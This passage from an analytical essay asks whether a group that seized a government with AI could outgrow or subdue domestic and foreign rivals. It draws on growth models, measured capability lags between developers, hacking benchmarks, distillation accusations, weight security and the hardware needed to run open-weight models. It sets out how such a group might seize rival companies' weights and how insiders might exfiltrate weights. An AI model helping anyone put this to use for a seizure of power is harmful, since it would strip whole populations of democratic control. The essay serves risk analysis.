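d*z*/d*t* = ρ*x* + λ₂*z*

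Here *x* is the gap in quality and *z* the gap in use. Each λ is the rate at which one gap would grow without the other's effect. If λ is negative, the gap closes, and at −0.14 it halves in about five years. β measures how much a country's use of AI improves its quality, and ρ measures how much an improvement in quality increases use. If both λs are negative, the lead shrinks when λ₁λ₂ is greater than βρ and grows when it is smaller.

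In one of Sytsma's examples, progress in AI is stalling. Both λs are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The follower catches up because the product of the λs, 0.0625, is larger than β times ρ, 0.005. In another example, both λs are −0.2 while β and ρ are 0.9, so the products are 0.04 and 0.81. The lead grows even though the follower copies quickly, because the leader keeps learning from its wider use of AI.

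In an intelligence explosion λ₁ is positive, and the quality gap widens even without any help from wider use.

A shortage of chips helps the follower by stopping the leader from using its AI as widely as it would like. But the leader can spend its extra income on more data centres, run more AI in them, learn from that use and earn still more. If this cycle is strong enough, the shortage instead protects the leader, because the poorer follower cannot afford to build as fast.

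Sytsma simulated thousands of combinations of these values. The gap closed in about a fifth of them, almost regardless of the length of the head start. In 39% to 62% of them, the leader became at least a hundred times as rich as the follower within 20 years. Longer head starts and faster investment made this outcome more common.

Sytsma does not present these percentages as forecasts, and they cannot establish how likely a runaway lead is in the real world, because they depend on the inputs he chose. He drew λ₁ evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five eighths of his draws assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. Those draws produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. In the model, a runaway lead rarely becomes this extreme within 20 years unless AI research feeds itself, though spending on hardware alone is occasionally enough.

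In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports that the runaway cases took a median of about ten years to reach a hundredfold gap with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one. A few of the cases with an intelligence explosion took only three years. Unless growth were much faster than in Sytsma's typical case, a group that had just taken power would probably have to survive for years before wealth alone put it out of foreign rivals' reach.

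He also tested what a follower could do after the leader had become five times as rich. The strongest package limited the leader's access to chips and slowed its research and data centre construction. It prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but only 11.5% of cases with one. Milder measures taken earlier generally did better than tougher ones taken later. If the same holds after a seizure, foreign governments that wait to see whether the new regime lasts would lose much of their ability to limit it.

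In Sytsma's model, a group that blocked foreign sales, as Davidson describes, would slow copying by rivals but also learn less from foreign customers. Sytsma does not examine that trade-off. The model also has no allies or third countries, and it assumes that AI can do any work a person can. It includes no rivals inside the leading country, so it bears on whether China could hold out against a captured United States, but not on whether a second American company could.

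### From one state to the rest of the world

A group that could overpower its own government might already be strong enough to overpower others. In an online debate about whether a coup would make a later AI takeover less likely, one participant reasoned that AI must be very capable before a small group can use it to take over a country. If that country also had a big lead over others, the group would probably soon be able to end the international race to build more powerful AI. It would presumably be willing to try, having already overthrown its own government.

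The other participant expected reckless competition between countries to continue. The first participant accepted that the argument fails if the international race is very tight.

This argument fails in a tight race because AI that can take over a state may not be able to stop a foreign developer. To take over a state, a group's AI has to outperform the people and systems that defend that state, which may be years out of date, but to stop a foreign developer, it has to outperform that developer's AI. Suppose American and Chinese AI are a month apart, and either is good enough to overcome a government that has been slow to adopt AI. An American group could seize the US government, but a month later China would have AI just as good, and it would have had a month's warning of how someone might use it.

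How strongly a seizure suggests a lead in AI also depends on who carried it out. If a company's executive overpowered the state with AI that nobody else had, the group probably has a lead, at least over its own government. A head of state who filled the army and civil service with loyal AI may have no lead over anyone. His seizure would be poor evidence that he could outpace a foreign rival, which would depend heavily on the gap in AI between their countries.

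### Taking over the rivals at home

A group that had seized control of a government would not need a lead in AI to overcome companies in its own country. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that a private company would be less likely to become, in effect, a world government if it built AGI first than a project led by one or more governments would. A company's home government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take control of it or threaten to.

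The note presents this as a limit on companies. A group that had captured the government could use the same powers to remove its rivals. This is an inference, since the note is about home governments in general, but it requires little beyond officials who carry out orders. The group could demand a rival's weights, put its chips to other uses and replace its managers. A rival whose AI was as good as the group's would be no safer than one a year behind, and in some ways it would be in more danger, because its weights and staff would be worth more.

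A head of state could start taking over rival companies immediately, because officials are used to obeying him. An executive who had declared himself acting president would first have to persuade or force the police and the courts to treat his orders as lawful, which would give the remaining companies more time to move staff and model weights abroad or rally support.

Rivals might also be taken over before the seizure, through what looks like ordinary policy. In the argument about Davidson's essay, the critic imagined a proposal to pool the country's compute in one project to beat China. The small print would put the leading company's managers in charge, or reserve most of the chips for that company's AI. The other companies would lose their independence, though formally nobody would have seized anything.

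Taking over domestic rivals could also help a group overtake foreign ones. Suppose three American companies have equal compute and a Chinese developer has twice as much as any one of them. A group that controls one American company has half the Chinese developer's compute. If it takes over the other two, it has one and a half times as much. The total amount of American compute hasn't changed, but a single group now controls all of it.

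The group's police cannot reach data centres in other countries, so this argument depends heavily on where the chips are and whose orders their operators follow. It does not apply to foreign governments, and Forethought's note suggests one way they could respond. If one country led on AGI, others could threaten war, or refuse to supply essential parts for making chips, unless it gave them the model's weights so that they could keep the balance of power.

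Such a threat would be less likely to work against a project shared by several governments, because the partners would have more combined force, might control the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer countries outside to oppose them. Forethought still favours a shared project of democracies, partly because the other members could resist if one government became authoritarian. But if a group captured the whole project anyway, fewer powerful outsiders could put pressure on it.

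A foreign government would have to make its threat before the group could do without foreign parts. A single copy of the weights might not be enough. If the group's research ran at ten times today's pace, four-month-old weights would be as outdated as weights more than three years old are now. The foreign government would need regular new copies, or enough chips and skilled staff to keep improving the model itself.

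The group might also make a deal with its rivals instead of outgrowing them or taking them over. Forethought warns that countries left out of the first AGI project might steal its weights, cut corners on safety or launch strikes to stop the project. To prevent this, Forethought recommends giving them a large share of the benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. A group that had seized power could make the same offer and, in return, ask foreign governments not to interfere with how it ruled at home.

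## How far the leading developers are ahead of the rest

Arguments about whether a group could outgrow its rivals start by assuming how far behind the rivals are, often four or six months. Several organisations have tried to measure the actual lags between developers. Their estimates for 2026 range from a few weeks between the top American companies to about eight months between the best American models and one of the best Chinese ones.

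### The leading American companies

The most convenient measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Epoch AI assumes that each model has one underlying level of ability and estimates it from the model's results on many separate tests. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and its GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores about 158.

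In late May 2026 the best models of four American companies were within about four points of one another: OpenAI's scored 159.4, Google DeepMind's 156.6, Anthropic's 156.2 and Meta's 155.1. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a four-point gap equals three to four months of progress. But the scores are too imprecise for that figure to be reliable, because the plausible range for OpenAI's model ran from about 156 to 167 and the ranges for all four companies overlapped. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June with 161, one point above OpenAI.

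Leading models now stay on top only briefly. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

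If an executive seized power with his own company's AI, then as a rough guide, a domestic competitor would normally pass him in seven weeks, so he would have to consolidate quickly unless he stopped his competitors from working. This is an inference from an ordinary commercial market, and the count of 17 may make the race look more dramatic than it is, since two companies a point apart can swap places with every release.

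### China and open-weight models

Comparisons between America and China overlap with comparisons between closed and open-weight models, because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. But OpenAI published the weights of a model called gpt-oss in August 2025, and the Chinese company Alibaba sells access to some of its Qwen models without publishing their weights.

Every model that has topped the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

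Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, reported that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). A small percentage lead can still amount to months of progress. On the ECI, seven months of progress is about eight points, which is only 5% of the leader's score. The Index also reported that the two countries had swapped the lead several times since early 2025, which is harder to reconcile with Epoch's ranking and presumably reflects a different choice of tests.

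Open-weight models trail the best models by four, six or nearly seven months in Epoch AI's data, depending on how the lag is measured. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The average lag was four months. This standard was generous, because Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results and treated the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When Epoch required the open-weight model's score to be higher outright, the lag grew to six months. The average difference in score was eight points, which would take nearly seven months to cover at 14 points a year.

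The lead is hard to measure partly because companies release models every few weeks or months, so a follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 lists three ways to handle this and prefers the last: compare the follower with the leader's model that scores just above it, compare it with the one that scores just below, or fit smooth lines through both series.

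A lag measured in months also doesn't show how far the leader has since advanced. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's composite index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. By June, however, Claude Fable 5 stood at 60.

The American government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on nine sets of problems covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. If a model has ability θ and a problem has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving it is

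*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and problem difficulties that best fit all the results, and reports ability on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a problem that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older.

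GLM-5.2, the next Chinese model, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in overall ability, and similar to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, in hacking.

Hacking probably matters more to a contest over a state than general ability does, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied it most closely. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and others requiring more than ten years' experience in security. It also had them attack simulated networks, including a company network of about 20 machines where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly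 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on the separate tasks and one nearly seven months older on the networks. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got through an average of 17 steps of the same 32-step attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI also ran ExploitBench, which scores how far a model gets in turning each of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading models achieved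 the test's most serious result, the ability to run any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine, for about 20 of the flaws, and Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

By October 2026 the top open-weight model for hacking was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. It was six to seven months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch also found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

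It is hard to say whether followers are catching up. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability was narrowing, but Epoch measured an overall lag of four months in early 2026, up from an average of three between January 2023 and October 2025. AISI also cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that it saw in April 2026 from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. People with no access to a data centre are further behind. In August 2025 Epoch estimated that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip reach the level of frontier models within a year or less.

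### What a few months are worth

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, judged by how long people need for it, that the model completes in half of its attempts. If horizons double every four months, a model with a four-month lead can manage tasks twice as long as its rivals can.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) contains a similar calculation. Using METR's data, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, estimated that open-weight models trail by 4.4 months and that the horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. The leader's tasks are then 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. The same formula turns the other lags into ratios:

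| Lag | Ratio if horizons double every 4 months | Ratio if they double every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 months | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 8 months | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 14 months | 11.3 | 5.8 |

Mozilla estimates that the lead matters in practice for tasks that take a person roughly eight to twelve hours, which only the closed models can do. Either kind of model can do shorter tasks, and neither can do longer ones. This is a simplification, because success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer, but it gives a sense of scale. A ratio of 1.74 is a useful lead but far from a decisive strategic advantage. Mozilla also estimates that open-weight horizons double every 3.9 months. If the open and closed trends both held, the open-weight models would overtake the closed ones in about eleven months, though the trend lines seem too short to support that forecast.

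The amount of compute spent on a task can matter as much as the lag. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GLM-5 trails the best closed models by 5.7 months on the length of hacking task it can complete. That length has been doubling every 5.7 months, so GLM-5 can complete tasks about half as long as those models can. But when the testers let OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex retry the tasks it had failed with a budget of ten million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), the length of task it could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. A developer with plenty of chips could use them to offset a lag of that size or to extend a lead.

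### Models that outsiders cannot test

These comparisons cover only models that the testers could use. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate may be too low because leading companies do not always release their best models, whether for safety, for profit or to keep a competitive edge. For example, Google DeepMind announced an "AI co-mathematician" in May 2026, but Epoch lists it as unreleased and has no ECI score for it.

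Anthropic at first limited Claude Mythos Preview to critical industry partners because of its hacking ability, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives and measured*. When CAISI ran ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38%. On another hacking test, CTF-Archive, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and Mythos Preview 66%. Mythos Preview was therefore well ahead of the other two models at building attacks from known flaws, but not at every kind of hacking.

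Companies also restrict the models they do sell. CAISI switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models before measuring their abilities, and customers cannot do that. A rival who only rents access to a closed model therefore gets less capability than CAISI measured, particularly for hacking. The company that owns the model can use its full abilities, and so could a group that controlled the company.

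Followers hold models back too. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A leader's private lead exceeds its public lead by the difference between the two companies' delays. If a leader uses each new model privately for five months before releasing it, a follower does so for one month, and their public models are four months apart, then their private models are eight months apart. With task horizons doubling every four months, the leader's private model could then handle tasks four times as long as the follower's, instead of twice as long. The five months is invented for the example, and people outside the companies generally don't know the true delays.

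The part of the lead that comes from unreleased models helps a company executive more than a head of state. The executive already has the models, while a head of state would have to get them from the company, whose staff would learn of the request.

### Flattering tests and unfair ones

Even for models that anyone can use, public test scores tend to understate how far the followers are behind. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models trail closed ones by more on tests whose questions are private, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public test scores. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though its data are admittedly imperfect.

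CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about level with two-month-old American models on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on a set of tests, some of them private, that CAISI had committed to before seeing any results.

Saturation has a similar effect. Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, a test cannot register further progress. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much this matters:

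| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 98.6% | 99.5% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4% | 92.9% | 95.5% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 41.7% | 80.1% | 78.0% |
| ExploitBench (building attacks from known flaws) | 21.4% | 57.2% | 40.7% |

Judged by mathematics and science scores alone, the leading developers would seem to have almost no lead. But saturation can also make a lag look too long when it is measured in months, because scores near the ceiling rise slowly. A follower that misses one or two more questions than the leader may seem to be most of a year behind.

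Differences in how testers set up models are the most likely reason a test would overstate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and *How far behind are open models* warns that some hosts may run them badly. CAISI avoided this by running the weights on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce the developer's published results. It also used a prompt that Z.ai supplied for mathematics problems, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without it. AISI did no special tuning and thinks it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly.

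The choice of test can affect the measured gap even more. Z.ai's own figures put GLM-5.3 ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding software flaws, by 84.5% to 83.8%, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On ExploitBench it trailed by 54.4% to 78%, and in a six-hour trial of building attacks it completed 130 tasks to Mythos 5's 247. A defender mostly needs to find flaws, and GLM-5.3 is level with Mythos 5 at that.

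### Which leads would last

Whether a follower ever catches up in an ability may depend on whether that ability has a ceiling. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a frontier developer whose training spending grows exponentially with a developer whose budget stays fixed. Better chips and algorithms make effective compute grow exponentially for both, but the frontier developer's grows faster.

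Let *P*(*C*) be performance at effective compute *C*, and let both developers start at *C*₀. After time *t* the small developer has *a*^*t* · *C*₀ and the large one has *b*^*t* · *C*₀, where *b* > *a* > 1. Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if

*P*(*b*^*t* · *C*₀) − *P*(*a*^*t* · *C*₀) → 0 as *t* → ∞

and "mighty" if the gap persists. Any measure that rises with compute and has an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach the same limit. A measure with no limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*, given some conditions about smoothness. Taking the logarithm of each developer's compute leaves two quantities that grow in proportion to *t*, and their ratio settles at log *b* / log *a*. Taking it again turns the constant ratio into a constant difference, so a measure that grows like log log *C* keeps a fixed gap for ever.

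The difficulty is that testers can measure one ability in both ways. Suppose a model gets each step of a task wrong with probability ε, independently of the other steps. It completes a task of *n* steps with probability (1 − ε)^*n*, which can't exceed 100%. The length of task that it completes half the time is about 0.69/ε, which has no limit. In this example the leader always makes half as many errors as the follower:

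| Errors per step (follower, leader) | Success on a 10-step task | Steps in a task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 0.5% | 90%, 95% | 69, 138 |
| 0.1%, 0.05% | 99%, 99.5% | 693, 1,386 |

As both models improve, the gap on short tasks shrinks from five percentage points to half a point, while the gap in task length grows from 69 steps to 693. Keeping that lead takes a lot of training compute, since halving errors requires roughly 90 times as much under a standard estimate of how errors fall with compute.

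Fogelson and colleagues use chess to show that the value of a lead also depends on its purpose. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a better chess program adds almost nothing against people, but it still has an advantage against a weaker program. They call rewards positional when they go to whoever is ahead, however small the lead.

They apply the distinction to dangerous abilities. Some of these do much of their harm once a model crosses a fixed threshold, such as reliably reproducing a known software flaw, and developers with fixed budgets may eventually cross it too. The number of targets an attacker can hit, the speed of an attack and the ability to adapt to active defenders may have no ceiling, or their value may depend on performance relative to others. They expect concentration in some sectors and diffusion in others. Where unbounded performance is valuable, they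 think owners of compute could entrench their advantage.

These sources do not discuss seizures of power, so what follows is an inference. Much of what a group would need to rule ordinary people probably requires AI only up to a certain level of capability. An AI a few months behind the frontier might be good enough to read messages for signs of dissent, draft decrees or run a tax office. This would make resistance harder, because a head of state could govern with AI that is far from the best.

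Past some point, better AI also adds little to the equivalent tasks for rivals. They could use AI a few months old to check whether an announcement was forged, draft legal challenges or organise supplies. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, argues that the best model and the most compute decide the contest between the United States and China, but that other countries can get AI sufficient for their strategic needs without building frontier models, because open-weight models keep catching up within months. He expects this to last only as long as companies fail to protect their models from cheaper imitation.

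Even a lagging model can do damage. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. Such an attack works until the user's software updates, even if better models exist. Either the group in power or its rivals could use one, though a group that controls a government would usually have more old, slowly updated systems to defend.

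Success in the struggle between the group and its rivals looks likely to depend on how capable each side is relative to the other. Each would be trying to break into networks that the other was defending, to predict plans that the other was changing, and to do both faster. A lead of a few months could therefore matter a great deal, even after both sides' AI had become excellent by ordinary standards. Fogelson and colleagues point out that even for abilities with an upper limit, the gap between leader and followers widens before it closes, and closing it could take longer than consolidation. They also assume that followers share in the field's general progress, but a leader that kept its discoveries secret would slow followers down.

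### From tests to a contest

The measures test models one at a time, without an opponent. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms, and each deliberately includes a route for an attacker. A group trying to break into a rival company would face staff who expected the attack and had AI of their own. Nobody has published a measurement of how much a four-month lead would help in that situation. The scores also do not reflect how many copies of a model each side could run, which depends on its share of the world's compute.

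An average lag may also understate the lead that plotters would have, because they can choose when to act. If Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, a patient group could wait until the gap was close to 14. Its members would know about their own unreleased model, so they could judge the timing better than outsiders.

The lag estimates also come from a period when companies sold their best models widely and published some of their methods. A group that had taken power could stop both, and automated research would let it gain more from each month of its lead.

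The testing might also stop. CAISI is part of the American government and would answer to whoever had seized it. AISI is British, but testing American models without their safeguards requires the cooperation of the companies that own them, and a new regime could forbid that cooperation. Foreign developers would still know what their own models could do, but they would have to infer the group's abilities from its behaviour, such as which networks it broke into.

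## What copied and published model weights give a rival

A rival that rents its AI from another company can lose it overnight. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, could use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide, according to Lawfare's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The department was using its ordinary export powers, and a group that had captured the government could send a similar notice to every American developer. After a seizure, a rival can rely only on AI that it runs on its own machines.

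### Publication, theft and distillation

People who download published weights have the complete model, so they can adapt it with their own data and train it to answer requests that its developer taught it to refuse. But they do not get everything they would need to build another such model. Moonshot AI, for example, has not released all the training data or every part of the training process for its open-weight Kimi K3, according to Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*.

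A rival that steals a model's weights gets what it would have if the developer had published them. Theft is the only way to get models that nobody has released, so only theft can erase a leader's private lead. The stolen copy doesn't include the filters that the developer runs on its own servers to block dangerous requests. It also doesn't include later improvements, so it won't get better without more training.

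Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without copying its weights. The follower sends a stronger model large numbers of prompts and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It can also ask the stronger model to grade the weaker model's attempts, or to write out the reasoning that leads to an answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes all three methods. The follower still needs a capable model to start from, chips to train it on, and access to the stronger model.

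In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that distillation, or training a model on answers from another company's model, mostly helps with post-training. Post-training refines how a model does particular tasks. It follows pretraining, the huge computation that builds the model's basic abilities.

A group that controlled the stronger model could end distillation more easily than it could undo publication or theft, because rivals can collect a model's answers only while they have access to it. Rivals would keep the answers they had already collected, but they could not distill models that the group kept to itself.

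### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese developers had run more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said the developers had bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once. It also said MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek's staff to a committee of the House of Representatives, according to Just Security.

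Anthropic said it had identified the developers from payment methods, internet addresses and account details that matched the public profiles of their staff. It published these conclusions without the supporting logs, and it competes with the companies it accused. It also acknowledged that AI companies routinely and legitimately distill their own models. Fortune (2026) described a dispute over where theft ends and standard industry practice begins.

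The American government also accused Moonshot after the company launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, said the government had information that Moonshot had used Fable to help develop K3, switching between methods of access to avoid detection. He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips, which Washington restricts, and had used similar machines in Thailand. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports these claims and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning that sanctions were possible.

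Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture. *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’* (Gokce, 2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman credited "self-reliance" for China's AI progress. The Insider's *Китайские власти пообещали ответные меры на угрозы США наказать разработчиков Kimi K3* reports that the commerce ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and promised countermeasures if Washington acted on them.

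Some of the evidence is public. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. The Insider reported his analysis in *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. The finding suggests that K3 trained on text written by Claude, but it cannot show how much K3 learned from that text, which is all over the internet. Researchers quoted in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) said that evidence for the claim of IP theft was lacking.

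The dates also make Fable an unlikely main source. Anthropic released it only in June and switched it off for part of the short time before K3's launch. Older Claude models, which were the subject of Anthropic's February complaint, remain possible sources.

In September Anthropic attributed nearly 200 million suspect exchanges to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. If distillation matters a great deal, blocking it should slow the followers, and there is a little evidence that it has. Reuters reported in November that Z.ai had missed the planned date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on American companies' increasingly effective defences (Reuters, carried in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*).

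That claim comes from one anonymous source, and Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, the same week. But if the source is right, the lags that Epoch AI and others measured depend partly on American companies selling access to their models. Chinese developers would then fall further behind once a group in Washington cut off their access. If Moonshot's account is right, they would lose much less.

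### How well developers guard unreleased weights

Less is publicly documented about theft. On 19 October 2026 the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities over the alleged theft of trade secrets related to Google's AI technology. The law firm Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) notes that the United States had never before used this law against Chinese entities, and that China's commerce ministry rejected the allegations. Trade secrets can be designs or code, so even if the allegations are true, they do not show that anyone has taken a frontier model.

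Leading developers publish little about their security that outsiders can check. When Anthropic tightened its protections in May 2025, it described them as a defence against criminals and other non-state thieves and did not claim that they would stop the most capable governments. A year earlier, researchers at RAND had judged that holding off the best state attackers would require help from national security agencies. Both statements predate today's frontier models, and developers may have improved their security since.

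Because weight files are large, a developer can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves the machine. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. A thief could copy a file that size in about three hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. At a limit of ten megabits per second, the copy takes 13 days, which gives the developer's security staff time to notice. The limit does less against an employee who can plug in a disk.

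After a seizure, these defences would also protect the group. Suppose an executive has taken power and some of his engineers object. They could help foreign rivals more by smuggling out the weights of his best unreleased model than by resigning, but they would have to get past controls designed to stop such leaks. Their best chance would probably come early, before he had decided whom to trust. This is an inference, since nothing published on weight security considers a leak to people resisting a coup.

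### What it takes to run Kimi K3

On 27 July 2026, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which consist of 2.8 trillion numbers called parameters. The company concedes in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3 trails the best closed models, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though not by much on the company's own tests. K3 scored 67.5 on DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks, against 70.0 for Fable 5 and 73.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. On CritPt, a set of physics research problems, the scores were 23.4, 28.6 and 32.3. K3 did worse in the British and American institutes' hacking tests.

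To run a model at a useful speed, its owner has to fit the weights into the memory of specialised chips. The memory needed is

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

K3's weights take up 2,800 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter and 1,400 at 4 bits. Storing weights in fewer bits usually reduces accuracy somewhat, but Moonshot used 4-bit weights in the later stages of K3's training and published the model in that form, so the 1,400-gigabyte figure is the relevant one.

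Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, and its newer B300 has up to 288. The table shows the minimum number of chips needed to hold the weights of K3 and of Z.ai's GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Memory for weights | H200 chips | B300 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 8 | 2,800 GB | 20 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 1,400 GB | 10 | 5 |
| GLM-5.4 | 8 | 750 GB | 6 | 3 |
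| GLM-5.4 | 4 | 375 GB | 3 | 2 |

A real system needs more, because the chips also have to hold the text the model is working on. Raymond (2026), in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要？*, estimates that K3 needs 12 to 16 H200s, costing 100 to 200 million yen, or very roughly a million dollars. H200s usually come eight to a server, so that means two servers. One server is enough with Nvidia's newest chips. NVIDIA (2026) tested K3 on eight GB300s, and Moonshot's model page on Dell's version of the Hugging Face site lists a Dell server with B300 chips as compatible.

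Raymond considers this out of reach for individuals but feasible for companies and research institutes. Cloud providers, large companies, better-funded universities and most governments either own such machines or could buy them. A state that wanted to resist could buy a thousand of Raymond's systems for 100 to 200 billion yen, a modest item in a defence budget, provided a supplier would sell it the chips.

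K3 takes less computation to run than its size suggests. Moonshot divided most of the model into 896 groups of parameters called experts, and K3 uses only 16 of them for each piece of text it processes. It therefore uses 104 billion parameters at a time, under 4% of the total. The machine still has to keep every parameter in memory, so a small organisation is more likely to run short of memory than of processing speed.

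Serving a whole country takes far more computing power. Days after launching K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it did not have enough, according to The Insider. If the developer could not meet ordinary demand, a resistance movement with a few servers could not equip every loyal official and soldier. It would have to reserve the model for a few jobs, such as looking for weaknesses in its own networks or planning supplies.

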